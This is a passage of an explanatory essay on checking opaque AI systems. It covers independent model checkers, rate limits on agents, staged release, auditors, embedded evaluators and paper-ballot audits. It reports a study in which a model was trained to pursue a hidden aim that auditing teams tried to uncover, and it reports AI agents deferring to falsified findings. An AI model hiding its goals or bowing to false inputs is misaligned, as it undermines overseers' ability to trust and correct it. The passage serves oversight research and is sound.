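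Another reply to the regress is that people can compare several independent checkers without understanding any of them. A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, offers some support. In the trial, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings of the advice by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the traffic light, but the doctors could use it without understanding any of the models.

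Checking works only if the checkers make different mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Asking one model to reconsider its own answer is an even less independent check. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased AI answers greatly reduced how much doctors gained from the AI's help, and that more reasoning by the model did not fix this.

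AI checkers may also defer to others, as people do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, gave false findings to AI agents that had already stated a view of a medical image. Whether the agents kept their view depended partly on who had supposedly supplied the finding. A hospital that uses such an agent to check another system should therefore hide the other system's answer until the agent has given its own.

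### Slowing systems down

Checks after the event can't undo every harm. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three ways to oversee agents: auditing their work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. Monitoring and steering can prevent harm, but only if people have time to react.

Limiting how fast an AI agent can act gives human reviewers time to check its work. The most damage an agent can do before somebody notices is roughly its maximum rate of action multiplied by the time between checks. If an agent may spend at most 2,000 euros an hour and a supervisor checks every eight hours, it can't waste more than 16,000 euros between checks, however strange its reasoning. Speed limits help when a system does too much for people to keep up with. They work even if the system is secret or incomprehensible, but they don't help anyone recognise a bad decision.

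Stock exchanges have the most experience with speed limits. In the Flash Crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second halt. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7 per cent, and they did so four times in March 2020. Halts can also backfire. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes if shares fell by 5 per cent and closing the market for the day if they fell by 7 per cent. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, the market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator dropped the rule.

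A speed limit also costs money whenever the system is right. A company that slows its agents may lose business to one that doesn't, which is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Limits are therefore more likely to last if they apply to everyone, as trading halts do.

Staged release applies the same idea to a new system. A company gives the system to a few users first and extends access if nothing goes wrong. This partly makes up for not understanding the system, because people can observe what it does without knowing why. But the early stages have to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one such case, while a trial with 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A staged release also misses harms that take years to appear, or that occur only when everybody uses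 the system. If a company has published a model's parameters by the time such harms appear, it can't take them back.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Independent auditors mainly address secrecy, because they can see what a company hides from the public. They can also test a system that nobody understands, as legally required audits of hiring software do. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result is encouraging for anyone looking for hidden loyalties, although the teams knew there was something to find. It also shows why auditors need more access than ordinary customers have.

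Auditors can also be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI company that chooses its auditor, pays it and decides what it may publish gives the auditor the same incentive to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors and collecting the fee from the company.

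In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could do better than visitors who come for a few days after an incident, as the researchers did after the attack on Hugging Face. Over months at the company, they could learn how its systems normally behave, see them before release and ask the engineers questions. That would make secrecy less of an obstacle and give the evaluators more time to go through the large volume of records, but it would not make the models easier to understand.

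The pledges are voluntary, and their value will depend on the terms. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish can't warn the public, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the company later may be reluctant to do so. Useful terms would include the right to choose what to examine, the right to report serious dangers to a regulator, and a published record of any request the company refused.

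### Sources that do not depend on the system

The most widely useful safeguard is a source of information that the system does not control. In many countries, for example, software counts votes, and few voters could check the code. In the 2000s the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed that an undetected mistake in voting software should never be able to cause an undetectable mistake in the result. The usual way to achieve this is to have voters mark paper ballots, which people can count by hand.

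People checking vote-counting software don't always have to count every ballot. Suppose the software reports that a candidate won 60 per cent of the vote. If the race had really been a tie, a random sample of 400 ballots would show 60 per cent or more for that candidate less than once in 10,000 times. Close races need much larger samples. In 2020 the American state of Georgia recounted about 5 million presidential votes by hand and confirmed the winner, whose lead was only about 12,000 votes.

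Paper ballots help with all three causes of opacity. People can recount them by hand even if the code is secret or nobody can follow it, and however quickly it counts, because the ballots existed before the software read them. Hand checks on a random sample of tax returns work the same way. This method works only where people can record a fact separately from the software. There is no such record of whether a feed has made a country angrier, though regular surveys of people who do and don't use the feed would provide some evidence.

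News sources are independent only if they have separate reporters. Ten websites that rewrite the same chatbot's answer amount to one source, and a chatbot that then cites all ten makes a rumour look well supported. A reporter who had spoken to witnesses at Bondi Beach, rather than asking Grok, could have corrected the false name that Grok gave.

Such sources are expensive, and they look unnecessary as long as they agree with the system. A government that closed its household crime survey because its results matched the police figures would save money every year, but would no longer know if those figures stopped being accurate.
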